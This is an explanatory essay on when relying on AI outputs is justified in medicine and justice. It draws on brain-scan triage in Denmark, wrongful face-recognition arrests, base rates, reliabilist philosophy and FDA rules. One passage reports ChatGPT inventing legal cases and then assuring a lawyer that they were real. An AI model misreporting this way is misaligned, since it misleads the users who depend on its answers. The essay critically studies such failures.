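# When is it justified to rely on AI outputs in medicine and justice?

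## What does it mean to be justified in relying on an AI output?

Doctors, hospitals, courts and police forces now use outputs from artificial intelligence (AI) systems in decisions about particular people. A program marks a brain scan as showing a bleed, and a radiologist opens that scan before the others. Another program compares a face from a security camera with millions of stored photographs and returns a list of possible names. The people who receive these outputs usually cannot reconstruct how the program arrived at them, and often have no time to find the answer another way. Relying on an output means believing it or acting on it without working out the answer independently.

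There are two kinds of reasons to rely on an AI output. Record-based grounds are facts about the system or its maker, such as reputation, past performance, and scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers). A point-of-use check is a test of one particular output before anyone acts on it. A hospital has a record-based ground if it trusts a scan tool because a regulator's clearance document lists a high detection rate. A radiologist makes a point-of-use check by opening the marked image to see whether the bright patch is blood. A detective has a record-based ground for taking a face match seriously if earlier matches led to the right people, and makes a point-of-use check by finding out where the suspect's car was that day.

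### A scan tool and a face search

RAPID ICH is a commercial program that searches emergency CT scans for intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). It sends suspicious images back to the hospital's archive labelled "suspected hemorrhage". In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) compared its flags on 844 consecutive scans from a Danish emergency department with the joint reading of two senior neuroradiologists. The neuroradiologists found a bleed on 63 scans. The tool flagged 55 of those, missed 8, and also flagged 203 scans with no bleed. A first-year trainee radiologist who read the same scans found 60 of the 63 bleeds and raised 72 false alarms. The scans date from 2021, when the hospital was running version 1.0. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since cleared version 3.0, which has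 much better stated figures, so this fair picture of one deployment probably doesn't represent the current product well.

The face search comes from a lawsuit that Robert Dillon filed in June 2026. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) gives his side, so the details of the case are allegations. Police arrested Dillon, who lives in Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. Police had searched for the suspect's face, taken from grainy surveillance footage, in a database of more than 38 million images, including mugshots and driving-licence photographs. Such software converts a face into a numerical template, measures how close it is to each stored template, and returns the nearest faces as a list of candidates, which in this case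 included Dillon.

According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026), the facial recognition match was the key evidence police used against Dillon's alibi. Yet the department's written policy treated such results as "strictly investigative leads", and police had other evidence that pointed away from him. A query of licence-plate readers found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the days around the incident. The suspect was supposedly a regular at the restaurant, which is unlikely if Dillon had to drive 300 miles to get there. Dillon also had distinctive physical features that the suspect lacked.

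### Relying, being right and having good grounds

Whether a person had good grounds for relying on an AI output depends on what they knew, or could have found out, before acting. Two other facts don't settle this: whether people rely on the output, which a researcher can observe, and whether the output is correct, which depends on things like the condition of the patient's skull or the suspect's whereabouts.

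A person can be right by luck, without good grounds. If a doctor in the Danish emergency department had taken every flag as a diagnosis, about one diagnosis in five would have been right, but the doctor would have had the same reasons for believing the other four. Good grounds can also lead to a wrong decision. Only 8 of the 586 unflagged scans had a bleed, so a doctor who moved an unflagged scan down the queue had a decent reason for doing so, even on those 8.

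Research on how people use AI often fails to separate these questions. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers and found competing definitions of appropriate trust. Under one definition, trust is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, so it is in effect measured by the accuracy of their final decisions. Another requires people to have justified beliefs about the system's dispositions.

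Scoring reliance by whether the advice was correct can mislead, though it is convenient in an experiment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations to AI advice raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The paper cautions that the contrast is not evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), which concerns large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), argues more broadly that research on decision support mostly explains how users come to trust a system, with much less on whether a specific recommendation deserves that trust.

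One repair is to grade the strategy. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) contrasts "outcome-graded" reliance, which is appropriate if the AI turns out to be right, with "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. By the strategy standard the Danish trainee should not have deferred to RAPID ICH, because the trainee made fewer errors of both kinds. That holds even for the scans on which the tool happened to be right. (It was only one trainee, so the comparison says little about trainees in general.)

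This is a clear improvement, but it leaves out the person's reasons for relying on the tool. A doctor who defers to a tool that is more accurate than she is, but does so because the screen looks expensive, is following a sound strategy without good reason to think it is sound.

At least one American court has considered whether an AI output alone can justify an arrest. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit against a detective over the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom face recognition had wrongly linked to cheque fraud. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". By that wording, an arrest based only on a face recognition match would be unlawful even if the match were correct.

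### How often a flag is right

How much reason a flag gives to believe that a case is positive depends on the tool's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate, and the calculation is easy to get wrong. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of all cases that are positive.

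A 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity are realistic for a tool that detects brain bleeds. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) cites studies in clinical conditions with sensitivities from 92% to 98.1% and specificities from 89.7% to 96%. If such a tool reads 10,000 scans, of which 1% show a bleed, it flags 95 of the 100 bleeds. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 clear scans, or 495. So 95 of its 590 flags are right, or about 16%.

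Now let 20% of the scans show a bleed. The tool flags 1,900 of the 2,000 bleeds and 400 of the 8,000 clear scans, and 1,900 out of 2,300 is about 83%. Nothing about the tool has changed. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Real base rates vary widely, even among one hospital's patients. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2025) found bleeding in 38.4% of patients with major trauma and 9.6% of those with minor trauma. In the sample used in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026), the figure was 62.7%. The table applies the same imaginary 95%/95% tool to each group.

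| Base rate | Group of scans | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Illustration | 16% |
| 7.5% | Consecutive emergency scans (Antulov and colleagues) | 61% |
| 9.6% | Minor trauma (*Real-Life Performance*) | 67% |
| 20% | Illustration | 83% |
| 38.4% | Major trauma (*Real-Life Performance*) | 92% |
| 62.7% | Study sample (*Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency*) | 97% |

The 2025 meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports a share of 49.6% to 60.8% for unselected emergency patients, close to the formula's result. It concludes that doctors cannot base treatment decisions on the AI output alone, but that a flag can still help decide which scan a radiologist should read next.

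RAPID ICH did much worse than that in Denmark, where only 21.3% of flags were right. The base rate is part of the reason. Two earlier studies of the tool used samples in which 52% of scans showed a bleed. At the error rates Antulov and colleagues measured, about 78% of the flags in such a sample would have been right.

But the base rate is only part of the explanation. The FDA clearance for version 1.0 stated a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 94.3%. With those figures and the Danish base rate, the formula implies that about 56% of flags should have been right. The actual share was lower mostly because specificity was only 74% in Denmark. Antulov and colleagues suggest that the patients' age may have contributed, since calcium deposits that look like blood on a scan become more common with age. A tool's error rates can change with the patients, and the formula reflects that change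 only if someone measures them again.

Of the scans the tool did not flag, 98.6% were clear, compared with 92.5% of all scans. The absence of a flag therefore raised the probability that a scan was clear by about six percentage points.

Face searches have a worse version of the same problem. A list of fifty candidates contains at least forty-nine wrong people, and if the culprit's photograph is not in the database, all fifty are wrong. The similarity score can't replace the missing base rate, because it measures how similar two templates are. A score of 93% does not mean there is a 93% chance that the two photographs show the same person.

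### Trust in the reasoning and trust in the behaviour

Sensitivity and specificity come from observing a tool's behaviour over many cases. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call trust based on such evidence extrinsic. They compare it to trusting a doctor because of a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from an institute with rigorous examinations. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands how the model really reached its output and that reasoning matches the user's idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. Understanding alone is not enough. A layperson can follow a small decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions, but gains no intrinsic trust from doing so without some idea of what good radiology looks like.

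In their terms, either kind of trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by making the model worse and seeing whether people's trust falls. Trust that comes from a polished interface, like that of the doctor with the expensive screen, would not fall. It is therefore unwarranted, like the lucky guess, even if the model happens to be good and nobody is let down.

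They argue that extrinsic trust is essentially trust in the evaluation. A person who relies on a published error rate assumes that the test cases had correct labels and resembled future cases, that little has changed since the test, and that the score measures what the user needs. I would put the most weight on whether the test cases resemble future ones, given what happened in Denmark.

 The Danish sample did not resemble the earlier ones, and the published figures failed there.

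Record-based grounds are somewhat broader than extrinsic trust because they include reputation. Jacovi and colleagues treat trust in a developer as trust between people that carries over to the product, and they do not include it in their definition of warranted trust.

A radiologist who opens a marked image compares one output with the evidence in one case. This point-of-use check does not exactly fit either of the 2021 paper's categories, because the radiologist need not know how the software works and is not consulting its record. Of the 203 false flags in Denmark, 71 probably came from thickening of the brain's outer lining and 58 from calcium deposits in the choroid plexus, a tissue inside the brain, and the neuroradiologists could recognise both. The closest idea in the paper is that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.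 Even a model that is right only half the time is useful to someone who knows which half, and a good check provides that knowledge one case at a time.

Such a check has to involve less than redoing the work. If the radiologist reads the whole scan from scratch and goes by that reading, they are no longer relying on the tool. The check must also be able to expose an error. ACLU of Florida argues that the photo line-up in Dillon's case could not do this because the software picks people who resemble the culprit, so a witness who then picks the same person is repeating the match. The person, program or rule that carries out the check also has an error rate. People, for example, are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence contradicts it.

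Philosophical accounts differ on what justifies relying on an AI output. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) holds that deference is rational when a system has demonstrated reliability, suits the domain and is transparent about its limitations. These conditions all concern the system. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) looks for conditions on relying on a particular output, because a generated answer can appear complete and authoritative without adequate grounds. It is disputed whether a system's good record can ever be enough to justify relying on a single output.

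### Why medicine and justice are hard cases

Errors in medicine and justice can do grave harm. A missed brain bleed can kill. Dillon spent a night in jail, pledged the title to his truck to post bond, and still has a mugshot online for a crime against a child.

The person harmed by an AI tool's error has rarely chosen the tool. Jacovi and colleagues define trust partly by vulnerability, meaning that the person who trusts accepts a risk. This fits a loan officer who decides to use a credit-scoring model. But an emergency patient does not choose the hospital's software, and Dillon accepted no risk when someone else ran a search that returned his face. The doctor or detective decides whether the grounds for relying on the output are good enough, and someone else is usually harmed if that decision is wrong.

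The true answer may also come late. Two senior neuroradiologists established it for the Danish scans, and the results appeared more than four years after the scans, when a newer version of the software was available. The delay can be as long in policing. The ACLU of Florida counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face matches. One, made in June 2021, became public only in April 2026.

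Osorio could show that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque, but an innocent person who was at home alone may have no comparable evidence. If the truth about such a case never emerges, nobody can judge the detective's reliance by its outcome, so a reviewer can assess only the grounds for it.

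## Can a good record justify relying on a single output?

When nobody can yet tell whether an output is correct, the system's record may be the only reason to rely on it. Computational reliabilism is the best-developed philosophical argument that a good record is enough. Durán and Formanek proposed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2018), and Durán has since extended it to medical AI and machine learning.

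### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek start from opacity. A computation is opaque to a person who does not have access to every step that supports its result and could not check them all. Even someone with a complete log of a large simulation would not have time to go through it. If justified belief required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe the results of a simulation of Arctic temperatures.

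Computational reliabilism builds on process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is just luck. Computational reliabilism applies the theory to computer simulations. It holds that a person who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is justified in believing it, and that nobody has to follow the simulation's steps.

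In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that dose-AI's reliability justifies hospital staff in believing that a given dose is right, even if none of them can explain how the program calculated it.

Someone still has to find out whether the system is reliable. Durán and Formanek accept four sources of evidence:

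- Verification and validation. Verification tests whether the program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for the same result in several differently built models. One of their examples compares two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy.
- The history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
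- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Nearly all the grounds Durán and Formanek give for calling a method reliable come from its record. Their view also differs from Goldman's in a way that matters for hospitals. In Goldman's theory, the believer need not know that the process is reliable, so a doctor who has never asked about her tool would be justified in believing its output if the tool happened to be reliable. Durán and Formanek want anyone who calls a method reliable to give reasons, though they admit they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

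A high accuracy score is also not enough to justify relying on a single output. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) treats reliability as a propensity, meaning that a reliable system would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases have come up yet. The chapter's example is a 2016 neural network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with roughly 95% accuracy. When its developers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing that a person is a criminal on this basis. In the revised theory, Durán therefore asks for three types of indicator: technical performance, sound scientific concepts built into the program, and acceptance by relevant communities after testing and debate.

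This is more plausible than the 2018 version, but less simple. If the network stayed 95% accurate on new, representative photographs, believing its outputs would seem justified under the original definition. Durán doubts that the accuracy would hold on larger and more diverse data, which may be the better objection.

### Do outputs need explanations?

Durán and Jongsma argue for doing without transparency. Suppose one program classifies skin lesions and a second draws a heat map showing which parts of the image influenced the classification. The second program is also opaque, so a doctor would need a reason to believe the heat map, just as she needed one to believe the classification.

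The argument is weaker than it looks. Developers could test the second program by altering the features it highlights and seeing whether the first program's output changes. If the second program usually picks out the right features, a reliabilist has little reason to object that nobody has surveyed its inner steps. Durán and Jongsma also list transparency among the indicators of reliability and call it "necessary, although not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

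*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm 2023) describes two views of when a clinician is justified in using an opaque output. The Explanation View requires that she get an explanation of why the system produced it. On the Validation View, it is enough that the system has passed the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and devices.

One argument for relying on validation is that doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is still unknown after decades of research, because randomised trials have shown that they work. Another is that explanations can mislead. A heat map shows which area of an image was important but not what about it mattered, and a clinician will tend to assume it was whatever she noticed herself. An explanation may also be a plausible rationale that had no part in producing the output. Holm replies that the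 ideal gas law is also false in its details and still explains how gases behave, so explanation methods might in time reach a similar standard. Determining whether existing methods help professionals catch errors requires experiments.

Holm's own argument for explanations rests on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient deliberate together. Suppose an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate, but not why it ranks this treatment above less drastic ones. Holm thinks accuracy is not enough for a decision like this, but allows that validation alone may be enough for others.

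Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors need to explain the treatments and their implications, but not the algorithm. That seems right if there is independent evidence for the operation, because the doctor can then discuss that evidence. But if the AI's ranking is the only reason to prefer the operation, she has no other reason to give the patient, and Holm's objection still applies.

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, takes a position in between, arguing that a tool's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, build on this and ask developers for a "construction model", a document that lists the main design choices, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Developers would give it to independent certifiers, who would vouch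 for the system to people who cannot assess it themselves. This requires much less than explaining every output. For example, a radiologist who knows that a program tends to mistake calcium for blood can use that knowledge without knowing how the program produced a particular flag.

### From a reliable system to a justified decision

Schmidt and Blatt think that computational reliabilism assesses the wrong process, because a belief comes from a computer and a person together. In their example, a rescue robot's screen reads "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this to mean that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful.

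The same goes for the Danish brain scans. Having a neuroradiologist open each image that RAPID ICH flags is a far more reliable way of forming a belief than believing every flag, even though both use the same software. Durán now accepts that the process includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain an algorithm. If so, testing the software alone does not measure the reliability that the theory is about.

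Schmidt and Blatt also want the required reliability to rise with the stakes. They use a familiar example in which someone remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays and puts off depositing a cheque. We would probably say that this person knows the bank will be open if a late deposit means a small fine, but we would expect them to check if it means disaster. Philosophers dispute whether the stakes change what a person is justified in believing or only what it is sensible to do. The dispute makes little difference to a doctor, who either way needs better evidence to operate than to look at a scan sooner.

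Durán and Jongsma agree that a justified belief is not enough to justify action. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups put safety first, and the prediction does not show which is right.

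Rare but terrible errors are a harder problem for the theory. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that such errors can undermine a system's claim to provide knowledge even when they are too few to change its measured accuracy. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of a face recognition program that almost always identifies the right suspect but misidentifies one person. Durán proposes running the program again under similar conditions. If the error does not recur, it was probably bad luck; otherwise it is probably systematic, and someone should find out which indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. In one real case, a program called NarxCare flagged a patient as a drug user because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, which nobody had considered when assessing the program.

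This reply has two weaknesses. Many image classifiers always give the same output for the same image, so the test would count nearly all their errors as systematic. The test is also meant for deciding whether to keep trusting the program, which doesn't help the person it has already misidentified.

Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) raise a different worry in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, about a clinician who has no way to assess an output on the spot. They argue that rejecting the output is a moral risk she cannot justify "then and there", so she is in effect obliged to comply. Durán and Jongsma advise doctors not to follow even a reliable system blindly, but that advice assumes that the doctor has some basis for judging the output. She does in the sepsis case, but she may not if dose-AI gives her a number and she has only a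 hunch that it is too high.

A reliabilist could answer that following a tool that does better than the doctor is good medicine. That answer depends on the tool doing better for patients like the one being treated.

### Which group's record applies to this patient?

Suppose a diagnostic tool is right for 96% of patients. It could be right for 98% of nine tenths of them and for only 78% of the rest:

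0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 78% = 96%

Among 10,000 patients, the tool makes 180 errors in the group of 9,000 and 220 in the group of 1,000, so more than half of the errors occur in a tenth of the patients.

If the doctor knows that her patient is in the smaller group, that group's 78% is a better figure to use than 96%. But 78% is also an average. In a group of 1,000 patients, the tool could be right 90% of the time for 700 of them and half the time for the other 300, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question.

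Every patient belongs to many groups. An AI tool may be 90% accurate for people over 80 and 99% accurate on a new type of scanner, and perhaps nobody has measured its accuracy for people over 80 scanned on it. A reference class is the group of past cases used to estimate the chance of error in the present one. The reference class problem is that the estimate depends on which group is chosen.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, recommended judging a single case by the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but a narrower class contains fewer past cases, which makes the estimate less precise. If a tool was right in 78% of 1,000 past cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 75% to 81%. With the same accuracy in only 50 cases, the interval runs from about 65% to 87%.

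Process reliabilism has a version of this, called the generality problem. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* illustrates it with the belief that one is looking at a computer. That belief comes from visual perception, from visual perception in favourable conditions, and from visual perception in favourable conditions at that place and time. These processes may differ in reliability, so a reliabilist has to specify which one's reliability determines whether the belief is justified.

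One proposal is to use statistics to choose the group of cases in which to measure reliability, by dividing the cases until no further fact makes a difference to accuracy. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) proves that this approach either gives no definite result or becomes trivial, so that "reliability collapses into truth". It could become trivial because, with enough detail, the group shrinks to one patient on one occasion. The tool is then either 100% or 0% reliable, depending on whether it got that patient right.

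So which figure should the doctor use? If she knows that the patient is in the smaller group, she should use 78%, or something narrower if anyone has measured it. If she cannot tell, 96% is reasonable, provided the patient arrived in the same way as the patients in the test. If the developer published only the overall figure, nobody can do better than 96%, even for patients who are plainly unusual. None of this refutes computational reliabilism, but it does mean that "dose-AI is reliable" is an incomplete claim until someone adds for whom. (There is also a mathematical limit on what data about groups can guarantee for an individual.)

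### Bare statistics in court

Even when everyone agrees on a probability, it can be unclear whether a court should rely on it. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The probability that any given spectator didn't pay is 50.1%. Civil courts usually decide on the balance of probabilities, so the organiser could apparently win a case against any spectator, and by the same reasoning against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid. Even if only ten people had paid, making the probability 99%, most people would still be reluctant to find against someone merely for being there.

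The Blue Bus case is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case. In the usual version, a bus of unknown colour causes an accident in a town where the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses. Few people think the company should pay on that evidence alone, but many would accept the testimony of an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time and says the bus was blue.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), explains the difference in terms of causation. If the bus was blue, its colour helped cause the witness's statement, but the accident did not cause the company's share of the traffic.

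David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), ask whether the evidence would have been different if the claim were false. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, but the market share would have been the same. They think this difference should matter to courts because of its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. If liability depends on how many tickets the organiser sold, a person at the rodeo fence hardly lowers his chance of losing in court by not climbing over.

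In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), Martin Smith distinguishes kinds of evidence by whether an error would need explaining. If the eyewitness was wrong, there must be an explanation, such as bad light, a faulty memory or a lie. But no such explanation is needed if a red bus caused the accident, because one bus in five isn't blue.

Other philosophers think that probability can be enough. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan, in *Legal Probabilism* (2019), defend the view that standards of proof are thresholds of probability. Lewis Ross, in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (2021), points out that a private person can suspend judgement but a court has to decide, so rules for individual belief may not carry over to verdicts. The question is pressing for DNA matches, where the chance of error can be minute and there may be no other evidence. A court that follows the usual intuition,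 rejecting statistical evidence at 99% probability but accepting witnesses at 80%, will probably make more mistakes than it needs to.

An AI output differs somewhat from a ticket count because it depends on something about the individual. For example, a bleed helps cause the flag on a scan. But if the patient has heavy calcium deposits, the tool might well have flagged the scan even without a bleed, so the reference class problem arises here too.

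A face search does worse, because it returns a list of candidates no matter who committed the crime. An innocent person can be on that list without any unusual bad luck. All three accounts would therefore support the Kentucky judge who objected to arrests based on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, at least when the conclusion is that someone appears on such a list. A score based on how often people with similar histories reoffend is even more like the rodeo case.

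Unlike a court reaching a guilty verdict, a doctor who offers a vaccine to everyone over 65 acts on bare statistics without accusing anyone. Even an AI flag that is usually wrong can be a good reason to review a scan sooner. The puzzle about verdicts therefore gives no general reason to reject track records in medicine, where the question is usually whether the expected benefit justifies the risk.

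### Conditions on a particular output

Another approach is to consider what basis the user has for judging an output when it appears. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* proposes three conditions for justified reliance, in addition to accuracy. The system must indicate the limits of its competence in a way the user can act on, and keep doing so when questioned (epistemic humility). The user must be able in practice to inspect the basis of the output and contest it (epistemic access). And the system must not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are (resistance to epistemic injustice). Doing well on one condition cannot make up for failing another.

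The paper applies the humility condition to *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. A warning with the first answer would not have been enough if the second answer had left it out.

On access, the paper discusses legal research tools that link their answers to sources. In one evaluation, the tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these responses cited real sources that did not support the claim. Such errors take longer to catch than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read a real case to find out that it is irrelevant.

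The access condition is the most convincing of the three, because it lets users check an output when they use it. Humility is useful too, but it still depends on the record. A warning helps only if warnings tend to accompany errors, and someone has to measure that over many cases. Accuracy scores can't replace that measurement, since medical tests of language models show that a high score does not guarantee that a model can identify when it lacks the answer.

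The injustice condition is harder to assess. One experiment cited in the paper changed the names on otherwise identical résumés. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the racial comparisons. That is a good reason not to rely on the rankings, because they depend on something irrelevant to the job. In another experiment, five language models gave fuller medical guidance when a question appeared to come from a doctor than when the same question came from a patient. This is unfair to the patient and may be dangerous. But it doesn't make the doctor's answer any less well supported, so it is not clear why the doctor would be unjustified in relying on it.

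The framework's thresholds also depend on context, so two hospitals could apply it to the same output and disagree about whether the user had enough access. The framework provides no way to determine which hospital is right.

### What has to stay the same from case to case

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) doubt that a doctor can use a model's record to decide whether to trust its answer about an unusual patient. A model could score 95% on a diagnosis benchmark largely through shortcuts and superficial cues. The doctor might look instead at how it performed on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the causes of the disease, which she is trying to find out.

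They conclude that "only something that *persists* across cases can underwrite trust" in a new one. They look for it inside the model, in mechanisms that track the structure of the disease and reliably control the output. This is difficult with language models, which contain many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. A model may reach two correct answers in quite different ways, so its success on one question is weaker evidence about the next than a human expert's would be.

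Queloz and Beckmann are right that something has to persist for a good record to justify relying on the next output, but it need not be anything like understanding. A hospital can measure the error rate in a random sample of last month's scans and make a good estimate for next month, as long as the software, scanners and patients stay much the same. Drug trials support treatment in a similar way when nobody knows how the drug works. This approach works for an ordinary patient but works badly for one whose doctor consulted the model because her case was strange. Queloz and Beckmann's argument is strong for her, since her case is not a random draw from any group of cases the hospital has measured.

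Stable software is not enough, since RAPID ICH's specificity was lower at the Danish hospital than at its FDA clearance. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that a mechanism that confuses calcium with blood was never tracking bleeding properly. They may well be right, but it took a comparison with two neuroradiologists' readings to reveal the problem.

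## On what grounds do medical regulators, professional bodies and hospitals accept AI?

The figures that did not hold in Denmark came from an FDA clearance, which is how most AI-based medical devices reach the American market. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A hospital that buys one often knows little more about its errors than what the maker had to prove to the FDA.

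### Clearance by comparison

The FDA sorts medical devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Most authorised AI devices are in Class II, and their makers used a route called 510(k), named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. On this route a maker has to prove that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market, rather than prove safety and effectiveness from scratch.

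The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, such as moving suspicious brain scans up a radiologist's queue. If its technology differs, the maker must also show that this raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The evidence for a program that reads scans usually comes from running it on stored scans that experts have labelled and counting its errors.

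A maker with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route if its device poses low or moderate risk. The maker then has to show directly that the device is safe and effective, and later makers can use that device as their predicate. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, which requires the most clinical evidence.

A 510(k) clearance is a record-based ground, but part of the record belongs to another product, the predicate, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with something older. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court described the process as focused on equivalence rather than safety. That description is slightly too harsh for AI tools, which usually come with their own test results, but those results cover only the maker's test scans. The Danish hospital could not have learned from RAPID ICH's clearance figures that the tool would flag a quarter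 of the hospital's clear scans.

### Software that a clinician can check

For some software, Congress chose a different ground. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain decision-support programs from the legal definition of a medical device, so their makers need no clearance. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four conditions. The software must:

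- not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as an ECG trace;
- work from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline;
- give recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient or carer;
- be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

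To meet the last legal condition, the maker must design the software so that a doctor can judge each recommendation for herself when she uses it. In return, the FDA does not examine the software's error rates before sale.

The first condition rules out RAPID ICH because it analyzes CT scans. This is slightly odd, since a radiologist can check a marked scan more easily than most doctors can check a risk score. Together, the conditions do not separate outputs clinicians can check from those they can't.

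For software to meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the product's purpose and intended patients, list the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. That description should cover the data they used and the results of clinical studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and whether any data are missing or corrupted.

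Only the facts about the patient concern the particular output. Validation results are grounds based on the tool's record, even when they appear on the same screen as the recommendation. The FDA does say it helps to show how the logic applied to this patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. That comes much closer to checking the output, because the doctor can see whether a criterion is wrong for the patient.

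Clinicians also need time to check an output. The FDA does not think the fourth condition can hold for critical, time-sensitive decisions, partly because automation bias increases when a clinician has no time to consider other information. A program that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can go unregulated, but it remains a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

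The FDA's 2026 guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a commentary by two lawyers (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), discusses the changes. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include several risk scores. The FDA also seems to expect less detailed disclosure. It made these changes without asking for public comment.

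Gonzalez and Newberger question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. Their concern is reasonable, because a doctor's check of a cleared device adds to whatever the maker proved, while for exempt software it may be the only safeguard that federal device law provides. The exemption depends on what the maker intended, not on whether doctors carry out the review. The FDA says only that developers may in some cases need to test this with users.

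The policy on single recommendations also makes the check harder. When the program shows one option instead of a list, the doctor has to think of the alternatives herself to find out whether that option is the only appropriate one.

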